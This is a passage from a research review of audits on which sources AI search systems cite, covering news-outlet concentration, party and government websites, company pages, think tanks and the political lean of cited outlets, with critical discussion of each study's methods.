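They also told the models who was asking, using 16 combinations of age, sex, wealth and political ideology. None made a statistically significant difference to the number of outlets or the inequality between them. This suggests the narrowing comes from the systems and not from who appears to be asking. The test covered only English requests with a US location, and it left out local news.

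OpenAI's models had the most concentrated citations in both audits, but the audits ran in the same few months and tested models that OpenAI has since replaced.

### Links and answers in Britain

In October and November 2025, IPPR put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the queries, which ranged from politics to celebrities and sport. According to Tobitt's *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (2026), IPPR analyzed more than 2,500 links. It counted only links in the text of an answer, and counted repeated links once.

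IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) emphasizes an outlet's share of answers, which is the percentage of answers that cite the outlet at least once. The results can also be expressed as a share of links, which is the percentage of all links to news outlets that go to that outlet.

| | Top news outlet | Share of news links | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% |
| Gemini | *Guardian* | 37% | 53% |
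| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% |
| ChatGPT | *Guardian* | 27% | 58% |

Of the four systems, ChatGPT relied on its top outlet the least by share of links but the most by share of answers. This could happen if ChatGPT usually gives several news links, with the *Guardian* as one of them, or if Perplexity tends to put several BBC links into the same answer. ChatGPT can therefore use the *Guardian* for 58% of answers while nearly three-quarters of its news links go to other outlets.

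The sample is also small. Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the 100 queries, so the BBC's 52.5% is 32 answers, and its true rate could plausibly be from 40% to 65%.

The outlets below the top one got very few links. On average, the top outlet had four times as many as the next. ChatGPT cited the *Telegraph* in 4% of its answers, GB News in 3%, the *Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none. The BBC, which blocks AI crawlers, did not appear in ChatGPT or Gemini answers.

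In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, the media researcher Rasmus Kleis Nielsen used IPPR's figures for the top ten news brands to calculate an HHI for each AI system. He compared these with 2017 figures for Britain that he and Richard Fletcher had calculated, mostly from software that tracked what British people did online. The 2017 figures covered online news that people reached directly or through search, news aggregators or social media, as well as television viewing and newspaper circulation. All four AI systems were far more concentrated than any of these.

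The gap is plausible for AI Overviews, where the BBC's 41% of links alone adds 41², or 1,681, to the HHI. For ChatGPT, the *Guardian*'s 27% adds 729. Nielsen warns that the comparison isn't like for like, because the 2017 data mostly record what people read, while the AI figures come from invented queries. He also mentions a study of France by Nikos Smyrnaios and Olivier Koch, which used a somewhat different method and found an HHI of about 2,000 for AI systems there, which Nielsen treats as highly concentrated.

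A more recent baseline makes the British result look less dramatic. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) estimates that the BBC gets 40% of the traffic to British news sites with a known owner, and that the British market has an HHI of 1,877 when sites are grouped by owner. The BBC's share of news links in AI Overviews is almost the same, at 41%. On this evidence, AI Overviews reproduce the existing concentration of traffic, whereas ChatGPT and Gemini replace the country's dominant outlet with a much less visited one.

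### More concentrated than what people read

Carragher's study compares AI citations with news traffic in up to 77 countries. It uses Wikipedia and Wikidata to identify the owners of 9,761 news sites, and takes traffic estimates for the sites from the analytics company SimilarWeb. Ahrefs supplied counts of how often five systems (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, AI Overviews and Grok) cite each site when answering questions from Google's "People Also Ask" boxes, which suggest related questions to searchers. More citation data came from AI Search Arena, the platform Yang used.

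Carragher found that AI citations of news were between 1.23 and 2.08 times as concentrated as traffic, measured by HHI. When outlets were grouped by owner, the range was 1.11 to 1.79. The increase was greatest in countries where readers spread their visits more widely across outlets.

Carragher also estimates that if AI Overviews handled all of Google's unpaid US search traffic, news concentration would rise several times as much as it does after the kind of media merger that regulators examine closely. The estimate assumes that visits follow citations, which Carragher did not test. The questions were general, and the ownership records are sometimes out of date because Wikipedia can be slow to record a sale.

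Clicks are a more direct measure of who benefits. *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) uses estimates from the analytics company SEMrush of the visits that AI systems sent to 8,082 news and media sites in 2025. Visits from ordinary search had an HHI of 57, while visits from AI systems ranged from 166 for Grok to 475 for Perplexity, about three to eight times as concentrated. All of these values are low by the standards of a national news market because the sample is so large and includes journals, foundations and other websites as well as newspapers, so the comparison between channels matters more than the values themselves.

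Perplexity's position at the top is surprising because its models cited the widest range of news outlets in Yang's data. One possible explanation is that users skip unfamiliar names in a list of links and click on the ones they know. Perplexity may also have changed. The HHI of its visits rose from about 260 in the service's early days to about 590 at the end of 2025.

Zhou and colleagues found that the largest fifth of sites received roughly 95% of visits from ordinary search and a similar share of visits from AI systems, leaving about 5% of each for smaller sites.

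### Fewer popular websites than ordinary Google

The evidence so far indicates that AI search narrows the range of news outlets. However, Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini rely less on popular websites than ordinary Google results do, and concluded that AI search will benefit niche publishers at the expense of established ones.

Their 11,500 queries included 5,000 searches by real users, 1,500 shopping queries, 1,000 debate questions, 1,000 complex questions from Reddit, 1,000 searches for local services and 2,000 factual queries, half written as questions and half as keywords. On 7 and 8 December 2025, they collected Google's results as they would appear on a phone in Newark, New Jersey, and put the same queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash through its API. They compared sources on the 7,439 queries for which all three systems returned sources.

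Across all these queries, the average Jaccard similarity with ordinary results was 0.18 for AI Overviews, or roughly three links in common out of nine, and 0.16 for Gemini. Ordinary results also differ a good deal between search engines. On a sample of 100 queries, Google's and Bing's ordinary results had a rank-biased overlap of 0.14, lower than the 0.23 between AI Overviews and Google's ordinary results across the main set.

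Another audit found more overlap between AI Overviews and the results below them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and found that nearly 30% of the domains cited by AI Overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results. They compared domains, while Grossman and colleagues compared exact pages, and an AI Overview can cite a different page from a site that also ranks well.

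Grossman and colleagues measured popularity with Tranco, a website ranking designed for research. The 1,000 most popular sites supplied 37.8% of the links in ordinary results, 36.5% in AI Overviews and 27.9% in Gemini. The gap was much wider for the top link alone, which led to one of those sites in 52.7% of ordinary results, 40.0% of AI Overviews and 32.6% of Gemini's answers. Sites ranked between 1,000 and 10,000, which have many visitors but are not necessarily well known, lost the most relative to ordinary search.

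AI Overviews did link to one group of popular sites, Google's own (including YouTube), more often than ordinary results did. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found a similar pattern at Baidu, the Chinese search engine. Baidu's AI overviews were considerably more concentrated than Google's for Chinese-language queries, and several of the sites they displayed most often belonged to Baidu.

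The result on popularity is disputed. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 across 243 countries. They found that AI Overviews linked to the 1,000 most visited sites significantly more often than ordinary results did, and to less visited sites significantly less often. Both teams collected results through SerpAPI and used real searches alongside shopping queries, but Aral and colleagues also included searches about Covid, and Grossman and colleagues collected results from only one American city. The gap in Grossman and colleagues' count of all links is only 1.3 percentage points, so a different mix of questions or countries could easily reverse its direction. Such differences are less likely to explain the lower share of popular sites in Gemini, where the gap is 9.9 points, and Aral and colleagues did not test Gemini.

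### How both findings can be true

Grossman and colleagues' findings on popular websites and the findings on news could both be right, because the studies count different things. News made up only 9% of the citations in Yang's data, so a system can link mostly to obscure sites and still cite the same few newsrooms whenever it cites news. Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models but about 4% of those models' citations overall. Many of the most popular websites aren't news outlets, and Facebook, Yelp and IMDb lost ground in AI Overviews too.

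A system can cite fewer popular sites while concentrating its citations on fewer outlets. The 21 big publishers that block Gemini never appear in its answers, which lowers its share of popular sites, and the news citations they might have received go to the remaining outlets. In IPPR's test, with the BBC missing, the *Guardian* received 37% of Gemini's news links. Blocking doesn't fully explain the lower share of popular sites, because they were still less likely to appear after Grossman and colleagues included blocking in their statistical model.

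The baselines differ as well. Ordinary Google results favor popular sites heavily, so a system can rely on those sites less than Google does and still rely on them a lot. Google News, by contrast, shows many outlets for each topic, so AI systems look narrow beside it. Grossman and colleagues also tested only Google's products, whereas the highest concentration in the news audits was in OpenAI's models. Gemini was the only model whose range of outlets Minici and colleagues could not distinguish from that of Google News.

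The ranking of AI systems by how concentrated their citations are also changes with the subject. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) reports Gini values for all the sites that four systems cited on consumer topics, such as electronics and sporting goods, between January and March 2026. Google's AI Mode was the most unequal at 0.78, followed by Gemini at 0.72, ChatGPT at 0.68 and Perplexity at 0.67. OpenAI's models had the highest Gini for news in Yang's data, but ChatGPT's citations were among the more evenly spread for shopping. Neither result is much help in predicting which system would be the most concentrated on a question about housing or tax.

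Grossman and colleagues' results for their most political queries fit the news audits better than their overall result does. When they asked what members of Congress and losing candidates are known for, AI Overviews linked to the *New York Times*, Politico and the Associated Press more often than ordinary search results did, and to congress.gov, the legislature's website, less often. Gemini, which had no access to the *New York Times*, more often cited Fandom, which hosts fan-written wikis, and Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia.

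## Which institutions are cited on policy questions?

AI models cite very different sources when voters ask where a political party stands. In May 2026, Mochizuki and Noguchi asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about American and Japanese parties. For the American parties, 67.2% of GPT-5's citations were to the party's own website, compared with 16.5% of Claude's.

The most detailed citation count is for political parties. There is some evidence on governments, but very little on companies, trade associations, think tanks and campaign groups.

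### Parties' own websites

Mochizuki and Noguchi chose 11 topics from the Manifesto Project, a database in which political scientists classify what parties promise in their manifestos. Every party in the test has a stated position on each topic. The researchers had language models write 33 questions about these topics. A typical question is about a party's current position on economic regulation and free markets. They asked the questions in English about five American parties and in Japanese about eight Japanese parties, and collected 3,861 answers.

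Each model received each question three times, with the user described as someone neutral who knew nothing about politics, a well-informed progressive, or a well-informed conservative. These descriptions made almost no difference to the types of source cited. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.02 between user description and source type in both the United States and Japan. Between model and source type, it was 0.33 in the United States and 0.25 in Japan.

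The researchers first listed each party's official websites. For every other cited page, they gave the address and the site's registration record to two AI models, which classified the publisher by type. The researchers settled any disagreements between the models. They then grouped publishers by how hard it would be for an outsider to plant a false claim on their sites. Social platforms and self-run sites were the easiest, news outlets and companies were in the middle, and universities and governments were the hardest. Other parties' sites formed a separate group.

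The US results differ sharply between the Republicans, who held the presidency, and the other four parties (the Democrats, Greens, Libertarians and Constitution Party).

| Share of citations, US parties | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the Republicans: party's own sites | 10.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Questions about the Republicans: news outlets and companies | 21.8% | 58.5% | 78.9% |
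| Questions about the Republicans: all other sources | 67.9% | 40.6% | 20.2% |
| Questions about the other four parties: party's own sites | 86.8% | 19.8% | 21.3% |

In Japan, the models relied on party sites much more. They received 83.1% of GPT-5's citations and 53.7% of Claude's.

Gemini cited the widest mix of sources. Social platforms and self-run sites made up 12.9% of its citations on American parties and 17.2% on Japanese ones, while GPT-5 almost never cited them. Gemini also linked to rival parties more than the other models did. About one in eight of its citations on American parties went to a rival party's site. A voter who asks where the Libertarians stand on welfare could get the Democrats' description of that position.

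Party sites also accounted for more of the answers' text than their share of citations suggests. In Japan, the share of text linked to the party's own site exceeded its share of citations by 7.0 percentage points for GPT-5, 8.5 for Claude and 13.1 for Gemini. By contrast, social platforms and self-run sites made up 17.2% of Gemini's citations in Japan but only 9.8% of the text.

Answers also stayed closer to the content of party pages. The researchers used software to compare the meaning of sentences in the answers with those in the cited pages. For GPT-5 in Japan, the party's own pages made up 89.2% of the closest matches and 42.1% of the loosest. This helps readers who want to know exactly what a party proposes, but it also makes the party's preferred description of a policy, such as "tax relief", more likely to reach them unchanged.

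### Why the ruling party's site gets fewer links

Mochizuki and Noguchi conclude that answers about ruling parties depend less on those parties' own pages. They suggest that so much has been written about ruling parties that their own sites are a small part of what a search can find. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, which has governed for most of the past 70 years, had about 47 million Google hits, while the other Japanese parties averaged 8.6 million.

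The American figures fit this explanation badly. The Greens had 2.19 billion hits, more than the Republicans (165 million) or the Democrats (399 million), yet the models often cited the Greens' own site. The researchers treat this as a counterexample and suggest that a party's publishing strategy can outweigh the effect. But other countries have Green parties too, so many of those hits may not be about the American one.

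The American comparison is also lopsided because three of the four parties in the "opposition" group are minor ones that newspapers seldom cover, so there may be few good sources on them besides their own sites. The results pool the Democrats with these parties, so they can't show whether the models treat the two major parties differently. A gap between the Republicans and the Democrats would support the researchers' explanation much better than the gap they found.

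The difference between ruling and opposition parties was much smaller in Japan, which had two ruling parties and six opposition parties, than in the United States (Cramér's V of 0.16, compared with 0.36). For every model, the share of text attached to the party's own site differed by less than about six percentage points between the two groups. This makes it more likely that something particular to the American parties explains most of the American gap.

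Three of the four authors work for QueryLift, a Tokyo company, and a donation from Yahoo Japan supported the research. The researchers probably tested the developer versions of the models, since they set each one's "temperature", a control over randomness that chat apps don't normally offer. ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer model differed in the mental-health audit, so the 67.2% may not hold for people who use the app.

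The questions ask what a party thinks, which also makes the models more likely to cite party sites. A party's website is a much weaker source on whether rent control works, and this test doesn't show how often the models would use one to answer that kind of question.

### Are government pages neutral?

Mochizuki and Noguchi put government and university sites in their safest group, which they define as sites "where authors are required to remain neutral and objective". This reasonably describes a statistics agency, but not the White House, which publishes pages arguing for the president's policies. Under this classification, praise for the president's tariffs counts as neutral on a White House page but as the party's own view on the Republican Party's site.

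GPT-5 may treat the parties much more alike than the ruling-party result suggests, because a party that holds the presidency can publish its positions as government policy. Only 10.3% of GPT-5's citations on the Republicans went to the party's sites, and 21.8% went to news outlets and companies. GPT-5 almost never cites social platforms, so nearly all of the remaining 67.9% went to governments, universities or rival parties. A large part of that share is probably government pages. If all of it were, Republican and government sites together would make up 78.2% of the citations, not far below the 86.8% for the other parties' own sites.

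Minici and colleagues also point out that governments can frame information in a biased way and publish propaganda. Whether citing an official source is a problem depends on the question. The labor ministry is the right source for what the minimum wage is, but on whether it should rise, the ministry is one side of the argument whenever its minister has taken a position. Useful audits would separate bodies that have a duty of independence, such as the Congressional Budget Office, from the offices of presidents and ministers.

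The classification also has no category for think tanks, unions, trade associations or campaign groups, only for parties, news media, platforms, self-run sites, universities, companies and governments. Claude's 78.9% for news outlets and companies on Republican questions could therefore include a good deal of material from lobby groups, depending on how the AI models classified them.

### More official sources than Google News, fewer than Google Search

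The two audits that compare AI systems' use of official sources with a baseline seem to have conflicting results. Minici and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used official sources more than Google News did. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini cite government and education sites less than ordinary Google results do.

In the first audit, the models had to find news articles. News sites made up 94% of the links from GPT-4o-Mini, 82% from Gemini, 78% from Google News and 74% from Claude. Claude also had the largest share of links to government sites. Compared with Google News, it gave much more prominence to the White House, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch. It also gave a higher rank to the State Department, the US immigration agency and the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Three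 of the four researchers reviewed the results manually and thought Claude was going to primary sources to avoid relying on journalists' accounts.

Claude did this even though the request was for "the 10 latest online news articles". Someone who asks for news about US tariffs and gets a White House page receives the government's case without any questioning from a reporter. A campaign group's page also presents the group's case unquestioned, though the group is less likely to have made the decision under discussion.

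Grossman and colleagues' result held after they accounted for a site's popularity and whether it blocks Google's AI crawler. Voting records and sponsored bills are on congress.gov, so the fall in links to it on questions about politicians means the AI answers were less likely to send readers to those records.

These findings are compatible. Google News carries few government pages and ordinary Google results carry many, so a system could easily cite more of them than the first and fewer than the second. Grossman and colleagues didn't test Claude either, and Minici and colleagues found that Gemini's mix of sources was the most similar to that of Google News. No study has tested whether Claude cites official sources more than an ordinary search engine does.

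In IPPR's British test of 100 news queries in late 2025, journalism made up 40% of the sources and government websites 23%, according to Tobitt. IPPR calls this a small-scale experiment. The government share would probably be higher on policy questions alone, because the queries included celebrities and sport, on which governments publish little.

The 23% also excludes officials quoted in the news articles. If officials made up 68% of the voices in those articles, as they did in the news stories Bennett studied, they would account for another 27%, bringing their share to about half of the total. This is only an illustration, because Bennett studied one foreign policy dispute in the 1980s.

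### Local questions in Britain

The highest figure for official sources comes from a test of local questions, in which ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of them and local news for 0.9% (Waugh, 2026, *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*).

Searchable, a company that sells help with visibility in AI search, ran the test on ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews. It asked 20 questions about each of 100 British towns and cities, on subjects such as crime, planning, housing, roads, council decisions and sport. That makes 10,000 combinations of question, place and system. Searchable used 30,000 prompts, so it apparently ran each combination three times. The answers contained 244,725 citations, or about eight per answer.

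The headline figures are uncertain because the same article gives ChatGPT's share for local newspapers as both 0.9% and 21.2%, the latter just above the 18.8% for national ones. The two local figures can't be shares of the same total, and Waugh doesn't explain the difference. The 21.2% could be a share of news citations only. The 0.9% appears in a passage about how ChatGPT handles council news, so it may cover only some of the questions. Searchable also has a commercial interest in the findings, since local newspapers that learn they rarely appear in AI answers are potential customers.

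The general pattern is still plausible, and other results in the test support it. Wales Online, in 18th place, was the only local title among the 20 news sources that ChatGPT cited most on local questions. On crime questions, police websites appeared in 95.9% of answers and supplied 57.8% of the sources.

Newspapers often repeat the official view too, as Hall and colleagues argued in *Policing the Crisis*, but a reporter may also ask a victims' group or a defense lawyer for another view. An AI search system that cites the police directly removes that chance. Someone who asks it whether burglary is getting worse in Brighton would learn how many burglaries Sussex Police recorded, but probably not whether residents had stopped reporting them.

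Council decisions raise the same issue. A council's page about a new housing estate is likely to be accurate about the number of homes and the date of the vote. The local newspaper is more likely to report that the leader of the opposition called the scheme a waste of money.

There is even less evidence on how parties fare on local questions. MHP Group (2026), a public relations firm that advises clients on how to appear in AI answers, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 100 questions in the last week of April, shortly before local elections. The questions ranged from bins to the cost of living. Labour appeared in 21% of answers, more than any other party. The firm counted names in the text, not links. Since Labour was running the national government, it would have come up often even in answers that criticized it.

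Auditors can also mistake campaign material for local journalism. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan congressional district cared about affordability, ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, part of a network of sites posing as local news. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited sites from this network in about half of NPR's test answers on competitive House races. The Beacon's code labels its pages as news articles, so an audit that relied on such labels would count them as local journalism.

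### Companies and trade associations

The closest thing to a count of corporate sources on climate and medicines dates from June 2023, when Li and Sinnamon tested ChatGPT, Perplexity and Bing Chat (since renamed Copilot) for *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge* (2024). They manually entered the same 48 popular Canadian searches, on climate change, vaccination, alternative energy and trust in the media, every day for a week. Some were neutral, such as "vaccination in pregnancy", and others were loaded, such as "why alternative energy is bad".

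ChatGPT did not cite sources then, so the source analysis covers 672 answers from Perplexity and Bing Chat. Both relied heavily on news media, business sites and digital media. Li and Sinnamon concluded that the sources had a commercial bias and found that their quality was uneven.

A single category for business sites leaves open the most important question, which is whose business interests the systems cite. On alternative energy, the category could include an oil company, a wind turbine maker and a solar installer, which want different policies. The two systems may not be independent evidence, because early versions of Perplexity used Bing's index. If Bing ranked company pages highly in 2023, both systems would have picked them up. The test shows that researchers saw a commercial tilt on policy topics early on, but its results can't be applied to the systems of 2026.

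Minici and colleagues' audit contains more recent examples. Compared with Google News, Gemini gave more prominence to Allianz Trade, which insures companies against unpaid bills and presumably appeared in searches about tariffs. Both Gemini and GPT-4o-Mini gave more prominence to Boundless, which sells help with US immigration applications. Such a company may explain the rules well, but it earns money from people who find them hard to follow. These examples show that company pages appear in answers about policy news, but not how often.

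Firms that sell AI visibility tools or services publish conflicting overall percentages. According to Tech Edition (2025), OtterlyAI found that corporate websites account for 36% of ChatGPT's citations and media outlets for 29%. Columbia Journalism Review cites a Muck Rack analysis in which AI models cited journalism 49% of the time when users asked about recent information.

Each result suits the firm that produced it. OtterlyAI sells software that tracks how often AI systems mention a brand, which is more useful to a company if corporate pages get cited. Muck Rack sells software that helps public relations staff find and pitch to journalists, which is more useful if AI systems cite journalism. Both figures could still be accurate, and much of the difference probably comes from the questions. People ask ChatGPT about software and shoes as well as the news, and company pages are an obvious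 source for questions about products.

Some policy questions are tied to the news and others are not. Someone who asks how the Senate voted yesterday needs news, while someone who asks what the EU's AI Act requires of a small company will find many explainers that law firms and consultancies publish to attract clients. If the corporate share of citations rises as questions become less tied to the news, it is probably highest on technical regulation, where businesses also have the most detailed interest in the outcome. Nobody seems to have tested this.

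A company's material can also pass for news. In August 2026, the website of KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, published *AI gives millions of answers every day. Here's where they come from* (2026). The article is a Muck Rack blog post on what AI systems cite, and the page's code lists Muck Rack's site as the original. If an AI search system cites the KIRO 7 version, an audit by domain would record a local news outlet, although the article was written by a company with a product to sell.

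None of these audits counts trade associations or consultancies separately. None covers technology regulation as a separate field, and Li and Sinnamon's vaccination searches don't cover drug prices or approvals. A study of a single industry may exist, but the general audits can't show whether, for example, drug companies' associations get more citations than patients' groups.

### Think tanks and campaign groups

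*AI Models Rate 'Right' Think Tanks Lower* (Pinto, Gailes and Chew, 2025) is the best-known test of how AI models treat think tanks, but it covers ratings, not citations. In it, five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek scored 26 prominent American think tanks on 12 criteria, including objectivity, moral integrity and research quality.

Center-left think tanks averaged 3.9 out of 5, left and center-right ones both 3.4, and right-wing ones 2.8, according to The American Spectator's *Artificial Intelligence Requires Human Understanding* and other accounts of the test. Think tanks on the right therefore scored about half a point lower than those equally far from the center on the left, and think tanks further from the center scored about half a point lower than more centrist ones on the same side. The comparison that got the most attention, between center-left and right-wing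 think tanks, combines both differences. On objectivity, the center-left scored 3.4 and the right 1.8.

MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, reports that the researchers work for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in the low-scoring group. The low-scoring group also includes the Heritage Foundation and the America First Policy Institute, while the center-left group includes the Brookings Institution, Third Way and New America. There is no agreed measure of a think tank's objectivity to check the scores against. A low score could be fair for an organization that openly campaigns, but that would apply to campaigning organizations on the left too.

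The test doesn't show that AI search systems cite right-wing think tanks less. Because scores are similar across companies, Pinto and colleagues argue that the bias comes from the underlying models and not from web searches. But a model that rates the Heritage Foundation poorly could cite it often if its pages rank highly in search results, or if a user asks for the conservative case for a policy.

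Even if an audit found such a gap in citations, differences in expertise could explain it, as Nyhan argued about Groseclose and Milyo's slant scores. Researchers could test whether the ratings matter by asking a model to rate a set of think tanks, giving it retrieved pages from all of them on the same policy question, and recording which it cites. The ratings would be much more worrying if they predicted which think tanks the model cited.

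The evidence on campaign groups is limited to scattered examples. Besides Claude's preference for the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch, in Minici and colleagues' results GPT-4o-Mini gave more prominence to Human Rights Watch than Google News did, and Gemini did the same for the Center for Reproductive Rights, which campaigns for abortion rights. Google News mostly excludes organizations that aren't news outlets, so almost any campaign group that a model cites will look favored by comparison.

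Counts of cited sources can easily miss think tanks. In November 2024, soon after ChatGPT's search feature launched, a writer for Poynter (2024) asked it, "Who should I vote for?" The answer featured recommendations on Florida's ballot amendments from *Reason*, a libertarian magazine published by a think tank. An auditor using a directory of news sites would probably have classified the citation as journalism.

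## Do the cited sources lean to one political side?

Two audits from the spring of 2025 seem to conflict. Yang found that left-leaning outlets received 14.5% to 26.3% of the news citations from each company's models, while right-leaning outlets received at most 1.2%. Minici and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet linked to outlets further to the right than those Google News linked to, while Gemini 2.0 Flash linked to outlets slightly further to the left.

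The two findings are compatible because Yang measured distance from a fixed midpoint, while Minici and colleagues measured it from Google News. Both audits covered Google and OpenAI, and both found that Google's models leaned further left.

| Share of news citations (Yang) | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Center outlets | 85.2% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
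| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Yang's text swaps the center shares for Google and Perplexity, but the columns add up to 100% only as shown here. OpenAI's models had the smallest left-leaning share but the most lopsided ratio, with about 48 left-leaning citations for each right-leaning one. The ratio was about 33 to 1 for Google's models and 20 to 1 for Perplexity's.

### How the scores are made

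Yang's audience scores run from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans) and are based on a panel of more than 1.5 million Twitter users. Yang counted outlets scoring between −0.33 and +0.33 as center. If the score is simply the percentage of sharers who are Republicans minus the percentage who are Democrats, an outlet falls outside the center only when about two-thirds or more of the people sharing it are from one party.

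The size of the center depends largely on these cut-offs. If a system cited only outlets with a 60–40 Democratic audience, which would score −0.2, all of its citations would count as center. With cut-offs at ±0.1, they would all count as left-leaning.

Yang counts the *New York Times*, CNN and the *Guardian* as centrist, but *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) counts the *New York Times* and CNN as left-leaning. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) puts the *New York Times*, CNBC and Business Insider on the center-left and *Forbes* on the center-right. *Forbes* received 2.5% of the news citations from Google's models, so counting it as right-leaning would raise the right-leaning share of those citations from 0.8% to 3.3%.

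American Twitter users are also an odd group to judge the political lean of foreign outlets. Five of the 20 outlets that OpenAI's models cited most count as left-leaning, and together they account for 6.1 of the 14.5 percentage points. Only one of the five, *The Atlantic*, has much to do with American politics. The others are Spain's *El País*, France's *Le Monde*, a Russian business site and Know Your Meme, which explains internet jokes.

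Minici and colleagues relied on Media Bias/Fact Check's raters instead, and converted the seven groups to a scale from −3 (left) to +3 (right). Raters can look at what an outlet publishes, and their scores don't depend on who shares it. But the scores reflect where the raters think the middle is, and an outlet at the center of American politics may be well to the right in Sweden.

### What the answers are compared with

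Minici and colleagues' result is a difference between averages, so it doesn't establish which side of the midpoint either average falls on. If, hypothetically, Google News averaged −0.6 on their scale and GPT-4o-Mini averaged −0.4, the model would be to the right of Google News but still left of the midpoint. The real differences were also small, apparently no more than about a fifth of a point.

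GPT-4o-Mini's shift seems to have been toward the center more than toward conservative media. It linked less often than Google News to the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and NBC News, and more often to Reuters, the Associated Press and the *Financial Times*. In a larger comparison, Jaidka and Furniturewala (2025), whose work Yang summarizes, sent more than 80,000 queries about 11 countries with elections to Google News and to a search tool built on GPT-4o. The tool's sources were also slightly less left-leaning than Google News's.

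Ordinary search results also lean left on raters' scores. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 55,936 queries to six AI search systems (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Copilot, AI Mode and xAI's Grok) and to Google and Bing. The queries were trending US searches from July and August 2025, related questions, and 2,281 controversial ones. Almost half were about entertainment or sport. On a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), the average cited source scored below zero for all eight. The AI search systems were no more neutral than Google or Bing.

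Gemini stood out because 6.4% of its rated citations went to the far left (below −5). Grok had the smallest share of answers whose sources averaged exactly zero, at 16%. That is a strict test, since an answer with one link to a slightly left-of-center newspaper fails it. Grok gave no sources in 82% of its responses, so its 16% is based on far fewer answers than the other systems' figures. Wikipedia made up about a third of all rated citations, so its rating has a large effect on every system's average.

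*Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) found that Bing and DuckDuckGo return more right-leaning sources than Google. Since OpenAI has used Bing as a search provider, one of its models could look right-leaning compared with a Google product even if the model itself had no political bias.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) found that the cited sources leaned right relative to Iceland's population. The researchers tested a University of Iceland service, built on Google's Gemini models, that answers questions about the European Union. They wanted to check its sources before the August 2026 referendum on resuming membership talks. The 287 questions covered the policy debate, which makes this one of the few tests of political lean on real policy questions.

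Researchers scored each news outlet by its audience in a national survey, taking the share of right-wing readers minus the share of left-wing readers. The 153 citations that they could match to surveyed outlets had an average score of +0.17, compared with about zero for the population. This rightward lean appeared for every type of question and was strongest for questions that asked for reasoning about policy.

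The lean disappeared in a near-identical run. The researchers put the same questions to the same model with the same search tool, but had it return its citations as a structured list instead of writing them into the answer. The average score in that run was −0.01, and RÚV, the public broadcaster, received 50 citations, compared with none in the other run. The runs were a few days apart, and the researchers can't say whether the format or the date made the difference. A lean of that size in a single run, to any side, is weak evidence about a system's politics.

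### Supply, blocking and wording

AI search systems may cite few right-leaning sources because they select for quality rather than political leaning. In Yang's data, 89.7% to 96.2% of citations with a quality rating went to highly rated outlets. If raters give high marks to more left-leaning outlets than right-leaning ones, a system that selected only for quality would still cite left-leaning outlets more often.

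This could explain why every company's models cite so few right-leaning outlets, but not why the companies differ. OpenAI's models cited the highest-rated sources and had the smallest left-leaning share. After Yang controlled for question type, Google's models cited more left-leaning outlets and fewer highly rated ones than Perplexity's. In Minici and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o-Mini's sources were more factual and further right than those in Google News. The ratings also aren't independent of politics, because organizations such as Media Bias/Fact Check judge both an outlet's leaning and its accuracy.

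A better test is to give every model the same sources to choose from. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave six recent OpenAI and Anthropic models the same search results for five questions about the US midterm elections, such as whether fraud was likely to play a role. Each set had three articles from left-leaning publishers, three from center ones, three from right-leaning ones and one that advanced a false claim or conspiracy theory. The publishers' political ratings came from AllSides, an American company that rates news outlets.

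Hagar scored the first three articles that each answer cited, from −1 if all were left-leaning to +1 if all were right-leaning. Although the supply of articles was evenly balanced, all six models averaged below zero, from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A balanced set of citations would score −0.36 if a little over half of the answers had one right-leaning source replaced with a left-leaning one.

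The supply of right-leaning articles still matters in real products. Hagar built the sets mostly from articles that AI systems had cited in September 2026. For three of the five questions, too few of those articles leaned right to fill the quota, so the rest came from a separate search.

The models might also have chosen the left-leaning articles because they were better. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of outlet names in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* They asked 12 models to pick one article for each of 3,855 news events, using sets from AllSides that contained one article each from the left, center and right. Most of the models favored left-leaning and center outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted with the names, and right-leaning stories did well under a left-leaning or center outlet's name.

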